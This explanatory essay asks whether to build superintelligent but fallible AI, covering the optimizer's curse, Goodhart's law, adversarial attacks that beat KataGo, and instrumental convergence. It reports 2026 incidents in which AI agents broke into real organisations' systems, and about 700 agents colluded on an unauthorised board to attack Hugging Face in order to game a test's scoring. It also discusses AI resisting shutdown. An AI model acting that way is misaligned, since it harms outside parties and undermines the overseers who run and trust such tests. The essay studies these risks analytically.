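# Should humans build AI reasoners that are more powerful than themselves but can still be wrong?

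## What is being decided?

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Besides answering questions, these systems would plan towards goals, choose between courses of action and, in time, judge better than the people who made them. They would still make mistakes, and people might be unable to see or undo some of them. People have debated whether to build such machines for about as long as electronic computers have existed, and in September 2026 a bill on the question reached the United States Congress. People in this debate often mean different things by "build", "powerful" and "mistake".

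### The terms

A consequentialist reasoner is a system that chooses actions by predicting their results and picking those that best serve a goal. A phone's navigation app is a simple example. Given a destination, it lists possible routes, predicts how long each will take, and picks the fastest. "Consequentialist" describes only how the system chooses, so the goal can be kind, cruel or trivial. The term is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name.

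In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described an early relative of the app, a program that played checkers. For each legal move, it scored factors such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, added up the scores, and played the move with the highest total. A learning version occasionally stopped to review past games, found the weighting of the scores that best matched the games won, and continued with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs played markedly better than their programmers.

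"More powerful" can mean better judgement, more speed, more copies or more ability to act, and a system can have one without the rest. Wiener pointed out that machines can outdo people at a task through speed and precision without being more intelligent. Copies matter because software, unlike a human expert, can work in many places at once. A system's ability to act depends on its reach, the range of actions open to it, which determines the most harm that one bad choice can do. A mediocre program that controls a power grid has more reach than a brilliant one that can only print advice, at least until people start doing whatever it recommends. Writers also differ on how powerful a system must be. Some mean a machine that beats any single person, while Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

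A fallible reasoner can be wrong about the world, about what people want, or about its own reliability. A navigation app makes the first kind of error if its map shows a road as open when it closed this morning. It makes the second if it sends a nervous learner onto the motorway because it treats the fastest route as the best one. It makes the third if it shows "14 minutes" in the same way whether the estimate rests on ten thousand past trips or on three. Errors of the third kind make the others worse because the driver gets no cue to check. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* recounts a much larger case from 2026, in which an Anthropic model hacked another company's systems after writing in its reasoning that it was "fairly confident" the internet it was using was simulated.

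A mistake is different from misalignment. Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals match what its makers or users intend, and misalignment is a lasting mismatch between the two. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory whose owner sets it to maximise production. It makes so many bottles that the unsold stock may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Better information about the market would not have helped, because the factory's goal was to make as many bottles as possible, whether or not anyone would buy them. The navigation app that misjudged the learner driver might do better after asking her one question about her preferences, but the factory would keep making bottles, and would make them faster if it were more capable.

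### Four choices

Suppose a company that runs a regional power grid wants help from a very capable AI system. Somebody first has to build the system. The company might then use it for forecasts and advice while its engineers make every decision. It might go further and delegate some kinds of decisions to the system, such as which power stations run overnight. Delegation is compatible with oversight, in which people (or tools they trust) check what the system does and can stop it. Finally, the company might give up the power to overrule the system, by contract, by design, or by dismissing the engineers who knew how to run the grid without it.

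One can say yes to some of these choices and no to others. Many people would accept superhuman advice on a cancer treatment but still want a doctor to be able to refuse it. The last choice differs in kind from the other three because the people who make it lose the means of correcting it. It is called a handoff when the power given away covers most strategic decisions, including how to build the next generation of AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, runs a laboratory devoted to the first choice but objects to the last. He wrote in November 2026 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams reported.

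That position may not be stable. In *AI #196*, published the same month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if people cannot build superintelligence without handing power to it, or can avoid that only by doing something worse, perhaps they should not build it. On this view, the four choices are a single choice made at the start. The view has some merit, because the choices overlap in at least two places.

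Building an AI system is hard to separate from using it, because a company can use a system without releasing it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, models that Anthropic has never released are helping its staff develop the next ones.

Wiener argued in 1960 that people who let a machine decide can lose the power to overrule it without choosing to. If the machine acts faster than they can understand what it is doing, their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but patients cannot stand because they no longer sense their body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch still needs to know in time when to press it.

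Still, the fact that one choice affects another does not prove that they are a single choice. How easily the grid company could take back a delegated decision depends on how fast the system works, what skills the company has kept, and how corrigible the system is, meaning how readily it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. People can influence all three factors, but how much they could do so with a superintelligence is disputed.

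### From Turing to Bostrom

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that people could build machines that would closely simulate the human mind, including its errors. He believed that a mathematician's liability to make mistakes was an "unavoidable corollary" of the power to hit on entirely new methods. A machine would show a lack of intelligence if it kept making the same sort of mistake and could neither correct itself nor "be corrected by argument from outside". So the reasoner Turing hoped for was fallible but open to correction. He expected such machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and, at some stage, to take control, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. In another passage from the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient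 by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought that even then humanity should feel greatly humbled.

Wiener shifted the worry from control in general to the machine's goal. He wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also saw a conflict in what people ask of such machines, which he illustrated with slavery. The master wants the slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

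The mathematician Irving John Good (1966) described the mechanism that still dominates the debate. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought people would never have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

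Gizmodo observed that people who quote this passage often drop the proviso, and usually also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good favored building the machine soon, but on that condition. The condition is odd because it makes the machine the source of advice on controlling itself, and the advice is worth having only if the machine is already docile and already right. People who know less than the machine would somehow have to establish both. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge complained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Good had not followed his own idea through. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

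The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* described his contribution as applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas". Bostrom distinguished forms of superintelligence that depend on speed or on many minds working together from forms that differ in quality. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* illustrated the difference in quality by comparing Albert Einstein with a weaker mind. Bostrom also argued that great intelligence does not guarantee humane goals. If that is right, nobody can count on a machine becoming docile, in Good's sense, as it becomes more intelligent.

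### Where systems stand in late 2026

Mathematics is the field where AI has most clearly surpassed experts. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, while working with the company's Claude model. Common Dreams called the claim unverified. Mowshowitz, writing at Thanksgiving, treated it as settled and reported that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the same issue he called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. The contrast fits a caution from the newsletter Understanding AI that most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. AI's lead is clearest where answers are easy to check, which is also where a fallible reasoner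 does least damage, so that lead tells us much less about how AI would judge a war or a budget.

AI laboratories' figures on how much AI contributes to their own research are hard to check. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks with internal data and staff. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration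 was due to AI, though METR called that number uncertain. In informal polls, staff using the strongest internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That is far more than the increase in the rate of progress, so either people overrate the help or it speeds up work that was not holding progress back. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a share-sale filing that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress, a decision it based on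 the models it expects to have. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet that threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

### The main answers

Supporters of building such reasoners soon include Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both oppose a slowdown, and Trump argues that only China would gain from one. Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for building slowly and under conditions, which the other large American laboratories have also backed, at least in words. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, would build only other kinds of AI, such as a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),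 a research group in California, opposes building such reasoners, as do Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, whose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit it.

These camps are less distinct than their labels suggest. MIRI's Aaron Scher told the broadcaster TVW that superintelligence built "with our current methods and our current understanding" would go catastrophically wrong. That leaves open whether he would object to building it with better methods. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He argues that the odds depend on what builders and governments do, so the question is how to build as well as whether to. That is a fair point, but people who concentrate on how to build can easily stop asking whether they should. Even Wang has urged his industry to drop the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

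Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more about "capture and centralized control of AI". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming. If either is right, the case for a ban on building it is much weaker. People would still face the choices about use, delegation and the power to overrule, because companies and governments can hand decisions to systems far weaker than the ones Good had in mind.

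## Why would a reasoner better than us still make serious mistakes?

A system that judges better than any person should make fewer mistakes than people do at the things people attempt. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a 2025 essay, argues that its remaining mistakes could still be large and that the system might not foresee them. The argument does not assume that the system has bad goals.

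### Learning by failing

The essay relies on the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. A person can memorise the physics of a bicycle and still fall off one. According to the essay, know-how is what people care about when they talk about intelligence, since memorised facts have no effect until somebody acts on them. People get know-how by trying things, failing and adjusting.

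One argument is that even a superintelligence will keep failing at things, because there is always a harder task to attempt. A system that has mastered the design of single proteins can move on to redesigning an immune system, where it is a beginner again. Its earlier skill will help, but less reliably as tasks become less like the ones it learned from. Nothing guarantees that the system will attempt only what it can do reliably, and its owners will have strong reasons to ask for more, since they built it to do what people cannot. On this argument, greater ability moves the mistakes to harder tasks, where one failure can do more damage. When a reader took the essay making this argument as reassurance that AI would be less dangerous, its author replied that it implied more danger, because such a system could outmanoeuvre people on purpose and could also kill them by accident, through some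 failed piece of "super-advanced physics".

The claim about learning is the weakest part of this argument. Readers pointed out that schools and books exist to spare people from repeating the failures of others. The author agreed but replied that nobody has written down the results of trying something radically new. That is true, but it may matter less than it seems. One reader suspected that existing data contain enough unextracted know-how to work out in advance how to do many things no human has ever tried. The same reader doubted that a dangerous plan has to be very hard. People might be able to work one out themselves if they had a thousand years to think and could make a hundred first attempts at once, with only one needing to succeed. Another reader asked whether the error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. It wouldn't,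 so the fact that a superintelligence would make mistakes is no reason to think people could beat it.

A third reader argued that mistakes "will almost completely disappear" at extreme levels of ability, because such a mind would simulate the world from the bottom up. A million identical particles can be simulated using the few numbers that describe one of them, and a small amount of data is enough to determine those numbers. The system could use its model of atoms to simulate molecules, then cells, and eventually people and societies. This argument is good for atoms but much less convincing for people, because people are not identical and errors from simplifying one level can carry into the levels above. The reader also made an exception for still smarter superintelligences, since simulating one would amount to building it. That exception is large, because designing better machines is the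 task that Good expected to set off an intelligence explosion.

Even a strong reasoner may not know its own limits, because judging one's own reliability is a skill that depends on feedback. Weather forecasters can learn what "70 per cent" means because they find out the next day whether it rained. A system that redesigns an immune system for the first time has no such record. A reasoner that did recognise its limits could refuse a task, ask for help or run a small trial first. The essay's author partly agrees that a strong reasoner would do this, and expects that a system aware of its power to destroy itself by accident might become reluctant to do some of what people ask. But self-assessment works well for tasks that come up often and show their results quickly, and badly for rare, slow or unprecedented ones, where people would most want superhuman help.

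### The optimizer's curse

Even if the reasoner has no blind spots and its estimates are right on average for every plan it considers, the plans it picks will tend to turn out worse than it estimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

The planner for a power grid might compare 1,000 plans that are all truly worth exactly 0. It has only estimates of their value, with random errors that follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any one estimate has only about a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding 3, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is about 74 per cent. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, so on average it expects a value of about 3.2 from a plan that is worth 0.

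Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows where such numbers come from. If F(x) is the chance that one estimate falls below x, the chance that all n independent estimates do is F(x) multiplied by itself n times. This gives the distribution of the highest estimate, whose average is

∫ x · n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x) dx,

where f is the bell curve itself. The average is 0.85 for three plans, 1.54 for ten, about 2.5 for a hundred and about 4.9 for a million. Searching harder makes the disappointment larger, although at a slowing rate.

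A short proof shows that the expected disappointment can never be negative. The plan with the highest estimate (the favourite) has a true value no higher than that of the plan with the highest true value (the best plan), and its estimate is no lower. So the gap, estimate minus true value, is at least as large for the favourite as for the best plan. The best plan's gap averages zero because the estimates are right on average, so the favourite's must average zero or more.

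The expected disappointment is greatest when the plans are equally good. If their true values are far apart, the planner picks the best plan more often and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler first overstated how quickly it shrinks, because their simulation contained an error. For three plans worth −1, 0 and 1, they originally reported an expected disappointment of 0.22, which their 2007 correction raised to 0.54. The planner picks the best of these plans 73 per cent of the time. With plans worth −2, 0 and 2, it picks the best plan 92 per cent of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21.

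Overestimating the chosen plan did no harm in that example, because all 1,000 plans were worth 0, but the curse does harm when a good option competes with uncertain ones. Suppose the grid company can leave its settings alone, which is worth 0, and that every available change is truly worth −1. If the planner considers one change, estimation error will make it look better than doing nothing about 16 per cent of the time. If it considers ten, at least one will look better 82 per cent of the time. With 1,000 changes, it is practically certain that one will, and the winner will look like a gain of about 2.2. In this example, a more thorough search leads to a worse decision. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* describes a similar danger in comparing charities, where a more uncertain option can rank above a better one because its estimate can be further off.

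A more capable planner would presumably estimate better as well as search more. Since the disappointment grows in proportion to the size of the errors, a planner that goes from comparing ten equally good plans to comparing 1,000 has to roughly halve its errors to keep the disappointment from growing. A strong system might easily do that in a familiar field, but in an unfamiliar one, the number of plans it can generate may grow much faster than its accuracy.

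To counter the curse, Smith and Winkler advise decision makers to treat estimates sceptically and combine them with their prior beliefs. If the grid company knows that changes of this kind are worth −1 on average, and that their true values vary about as much as the estimates err, it should place the expected value of each change halfway between −1 and the estimate. A change that scores +0.5 then has an expected value of −0.25, so the company should leave its settings alone. A planner that always corrects its estimates this way avoids the curse entirely, provided its prior beliefs are right. Ben-Haim asks where those beliefs come from. For routine maintenance they can come from thousands of past jobs, but for a plan unlike anything tried before, the planner has to guess how wrong its estimates are.

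The calculations also assume that each estimate errs independently. In practice, many plans share an assumption, such as a forecast of next winter's demand. An error in that forecast raises or lowers all the estimates together. This reduces the curse, because no plan gains an unfair advantage, but it also means that comparing more plans won't reveal the error.

### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school that wants educated pupils but rewards teachers for exam results may get pupils who are good at exams and little else. This can happen even if the exam board marks every paper correctly, because teachers who push hard to raise exam results can do so without educating their pupils better.

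In the optimizer's curse, the planner estimates the right thing but gets some of the numbers wrong. A second, independent estimate of the chosen plan distinguishes this from Goodhart's law. In the example with 1,000 worthless plans, the new estimate averages 0, and the planner discovers its error. In the exam case, a second marking confirms the excellent results, just as any audit of Wiener's bottle factory would confirm its bottle count. More careful measurement therefore corrects the optimizer's curse but does nothing about Goodhart's law.

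*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects examples from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding results. The method's best-known success is "Move 37", a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that went against centuries of conventional wisdom about the board game Go. The paper argues that the same process also produces solutions that earn the reward without doing what its designers intended. The method rewards whatever scores well, whether or not any human has ever done it, so it has no separate way to find brilliant moves and exclude cheats. A more inventive system will therefore probably be better at finding both, unless its makers improve the reward as quickly as the system learns to exploit it.

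### The Go programs that lost to bad players

Go also provides the best-measured case of a superhuman system with a serious blind spot. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Like any player, this attacker could only place stones or pass, but it could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

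Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

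They trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found a deeper flaw. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it, a danger that human players easily avoid. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. Searching longer helped KataGo only partly. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

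Yet the attacker played Go so badly that even amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games, learned its strategy and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's confidence suggests that a strong reasoner may not know its limits. For most of a typical lost game, the program put its chance of winning above 99 per cent. Often it detected the danger only one move before losing the ring, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as remaining confident many moves after it could no longer save the game. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, with immediate and perfect feedback on who had won. Few reasoners will have better conditions for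 learning how reliable they are. But nobody built rings like this in those games, and KataGo's confidence was reliable only for games like the ones it had played.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was a nine-round arms race in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The other replaced the usual type of neural network with a vision transformer. The table gives results against attackers that relied on rings, with the first three rows from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

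| Program | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| The same version | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
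| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers, so they do not form a trend, but every defence failed against an opponent that had time to study it. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 per cent of games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, although this worked less well when KataGo searched more. Each defence did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the arms-race program when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness.

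The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the results may not hold for today's Go programs. In *Beyond the Board*, a discussion of the results, KataGo's developer pointed out that several attacks that seemed new still exploited rings. There may therefore be fewer flaws than attacks, but a program given many examples of one flaw still failed to learn the general idea, which a beginner can pick up from a short explanation.

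Nobody in ordinary life trains a special opponent for every decision, but a powerful planner does not necessarily need an opponent to go wrong. When it searches a huge number of plans for the one it rates highest, it is also searching for situations that it overrates. If its judgement has a flaw like KataGo's, a wide enough search may find it. KataGo remained superhuman against normal opponents, and Wang and colleagues allowed that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They also noted that enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 without, as far as they knew, anyone exploiting these weaknesses. That is reassuring for ordinary players, but it also suggests that ordinary use can't be relied on to reveal such errors.

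### What a theorem rules out

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that no system can have all three properties in the title. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate. The system reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve. So if a system avoids false claims by answering "don't know" when it is uncertain, and people trust it, there will be some problem that a human can provably solve and the system has no chance of solving.

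The proof adapts ideas from the logician Kurt Gödel and from Turing. It concerns a system, A, that judges whether computer programs always finish or might run for ever. Panigrahy and Sharan build a program, G, whose input is another program and a supposed record of A's reasoning about it. If the record is genuine and ends with A declaring that the other program always finishes, G runs that program and then gives an output different from that program's. Otherwise, G stops at once.

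If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it only runs programs that A has correctly classified as finishing. But an accurate A can never give the answer that G finishes. If it did, somebody could feed G to itself along with the record of that answer, and G would have to give an output different from its own, which is impossible. So an accurate A must give no answer about G or answer "don't know". People who trust A can solve this problem even though A cannot, because they assume that A is accurate and can then prove in a few lines that G finishes.

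Panigrahy and Sharan proved a version of this result for systems that give probabilities and only have to be right to within 25 percentage points. If such a system always finishes its own work, some program provably finishes with a probability of at least 99 per cent, yet the system always abstains on it. Teaching a system to handle G does not solve the problem, because one can build a new G for the improved system.

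The theorem is weaker than its summary sounds because it covers only the worst case. A system could fail on G and on nothing else that anyone cares about, though Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that self-reference like G's may turn up in general-purpose systems. The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict. A system that missed a single problem, such as G, would not meet it, even if it outperformed every human at medicine, engineering and law. The theorem also doesn't show that people reason better than machines, because the human proof about G depends on trusting A and fails if that trust is misplaced.

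The theorem shows that if people assume a system is never wrong, and it can solve everything they can provably solve, then it must make a false claim somewhere. It does not show that a superhuman system must make mistakes, because an accurate system can say "don't know", nor does it show how often false claims would occur or how much they would matter. I would put it well below the Go results as evidence about serious mistakes in practice.

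### Two kinds of error in 2026

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 involved far more general systems than KataGo. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests were misconfigured, and code that Mythos 5 had released ran on 15 systems. The models mistook real targets for part of a simulation, and one was "fairly confident" that they were.

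This was mainly an error about the world, which people helped to cause by setting up the tests badly, but it was also an error about reliability. "Fairly confident" may be a reasonable description of the model's evidence, but it is not enough to justify an action that would harm a real company if the guess were wrong. Someone who is fairly confident that a gun is unloaded should still not point it at anyone. A reasoner that took its limits into account would have weighed the delay of stopping to check against the harm of being wrong.

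The other incident began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they seemed to be trying more to understand how the test was scored than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

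These agents knew that their target was real, but they were wrong about what people wanted. No one at OpenAI wanted them to break into another company to learn about a score. This resembles Goodhart's law, because the test was supposed to measure skill and the agents pursued the measure itself. It is harder to say whether this was a single mistake or misalignment. That 700 agents did it suggests something more lasting than one unlucky choice, but they could read each other's messages, so they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence. They are more like the grid plans that share one bad forecast, and they show why running many copies of a system is a poor substitute for a second opinion.

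The two errors need different remedies. Reliable information that the targets were real might well have stopped the Anthropic models. The OpenAI agents already had that information, and a more accurate understanding of the world could have made them better at the attack.

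## Could we have the benefits without building goal-seeking systems?

Because they were pursuing a result, the agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI's test was scored. A system that only predicted the scoring method might have been wrong, but it could not have broken in. If AI could provide its benefits without pursuing results, people might get superhuman judgement and still be able to catch its mistakes.

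### Why goals make errors worse

Suppose two AI systems work for a power grid, and both wrongly believe that an old transmission line can carry twice as much power as it really can. One only makes forecasts, so it gives an engineer a wrong number. This does no harm until she acts on it, and she can check it first. The other controls the switches and has the goal of delivering power as cheaply as possible, so it overloads the line. If the engineers try to take the line out of service, the system has a reason to stop them, because it calculates that losing the line would make power more expensive.

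Almost any goal provides such reasons. A system that is switched off cannot cut the cost of electricity, win an election or cure malaria. More money and computing power would help with all three. And if people gave the system a different goal, it would stop working on the current one. Most goals are therefore easier to reach if the system keeps running, gains resources and avoids being changed, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. The system only needs to be able to notice that these steps help. It doesn't need a survival instinct or ill will.

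Goals can conflict even when they seem compatible. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they become rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio gives the example of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions don't make clear what counts as harm. The AI misunderstands what people want, and this leads to catastrophe because it is able to pursue a goal.

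Grace sets out the wider argument for expecting a catastrophe in three premises:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes that such systems pursue will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power.

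The argument for the first premise is that goal-directed systems are valuable to businesses and may also emerge from training that was not meant to produce them. The argument for the second is that it is hard to find a safe goal and to give it to a machine. Grace disputes all three premises, but her objection to the first matters most here.

### Useful systems that maximise nothing

Instrumental convergence is most severe in a utility maximiser, a system that always takes the action it expects to score highest on one fixed measure of how good the world is. Such a system has a reason to control anything that could raise the score. Grace points out that no real system can maximise utility this way, because the calculations are intractable. Real systems are "pseudo-agents", which push towards a goal in some circumstances but don't take every opportunity to advance it. She places systems on a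 spectrum of how far they go to advance a goal, with a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

Many useful systems could be more like a thermostat than a strong goal-seeker. Grace imagines a robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to do so, and none of its rules would lead it to improve itself. A deadline also helps, because someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game getting rich.

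Businesses have a reason to want more than this, because a goal-directed system saves its owner from working out what to do. But if maximisers are hard to control, they will cause smaller problems that put buyers off. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Grace therefore expects businesses to choose systems that fall well short of maximisers but are still more goal-seeking than is good for society, since other people bear some of the harm.

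One counterargument is that systems might drift towards maximisation by themselves. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. A system that noticed this would have a reason to make its preferences consistent. Grace replies that this attempt may fail. In her example, the system also values oranges the same as bananas. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to value the two equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so it can still pay for swaps that return it to the fruit it started with.

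Grace guessed in 2022 that the systems of the time were closer to bundles of reflexes. Systems now on the market go well beyond her tidying robot. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a route that nobody had designed for them, which she said a reflex-based system should not do, though they were still far from building a mining empire.

### Does great ability require goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks systems like the tidying robot can't do the most important tasks. He debated this with the researcher Richard Ngo in 2021. Rohin Shah summarized the debate for his alignment newsletter, and he and Yudkowsky went over the summary that November. Ngo also corrected it.

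In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky argues that somebody will eventually build AI that can destroy the world unless somebody else first uses AI to prevent it. Preventing it would take a plan that changes the world, and the simplest way to get one is to forecast what might happen, look for obstacles and search for ways around them. Relying on a long list of shallow rules instead would soon go wrong. Developers keep selecting the systems that do the most impressive things, so he argues that they will eventually select systems that plan in this general way. Selecting for impressive results does not ensure that those systems have good goals. Yudkowsky objected to some of Shah's wording but accepted that "we should expect an existential catastrophe by default".

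Ngo replied that less general or less goal-directed systems might give people enough help, for example with alignment research. An AI could also state a plan without carrying it out, or aim for plans with certain properties, such as deference to its user, instead of outcomes in the world.

Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the power of the plan, no matter who carried it out. A plan for building molecular machines might contain megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and no human could check what all those instructions would do. A hint that helps a mathematician prove a theorem is safe, but it won't save the world. He suspected that optimists think of the molecular machines when asked how useful their AI would be, but of the hint when asked how safe it is.

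Shah agreed that this kind of planning is what makes AI frightening, but he saw a middle ground between the two examples. He argued that a stated plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads. If people carry out the plans, an AI would therefore have to be more intelligent to cause disaster, perhaps more intelligent than it needs to be to give decisive help. He also expected AI's rules to become deeper gradually, whereas he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

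Events since 2021 have supported Ngo and Shah's view of the order in which abilities arrive, since models that cannot take over the world now do a substantial share of the research at Anthropic. But developers trained those models to complete tasks, so their success does not show that anyone can have the ability without the goals, nor does it refute Yudkowsky's point about checking. A computer can verify a proof written in Lean, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason, but there is no comparable way to check a plan to reorganise an economy.

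A related argument predicts that highly capable systems will be ruthless by default, caring about people and social norms only as far as these affect their goals. Much of AI's ability comes from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world, and both methods select whatever achieves the desired result. A ruthless system can still make mistakes, and it can be harmless if, like a Go program, it cannot think about blackmail. But sooner or later people will build AI that can found a company and run it for years.

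Human beings seem to be a counterexample, since they also learn from rewards and most of them care about others. The reply is that evolution gave people an unusual set of rewards, which nobody knows how to reproduce. A learning system would not discover these rewards, because its designers supply them. Training might still produce concern for others if such concern helps minds with limited data and computing power perform better. But some people are highly capable and have no conscience, so ability does not seem to depend on having one.

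### Strange drives

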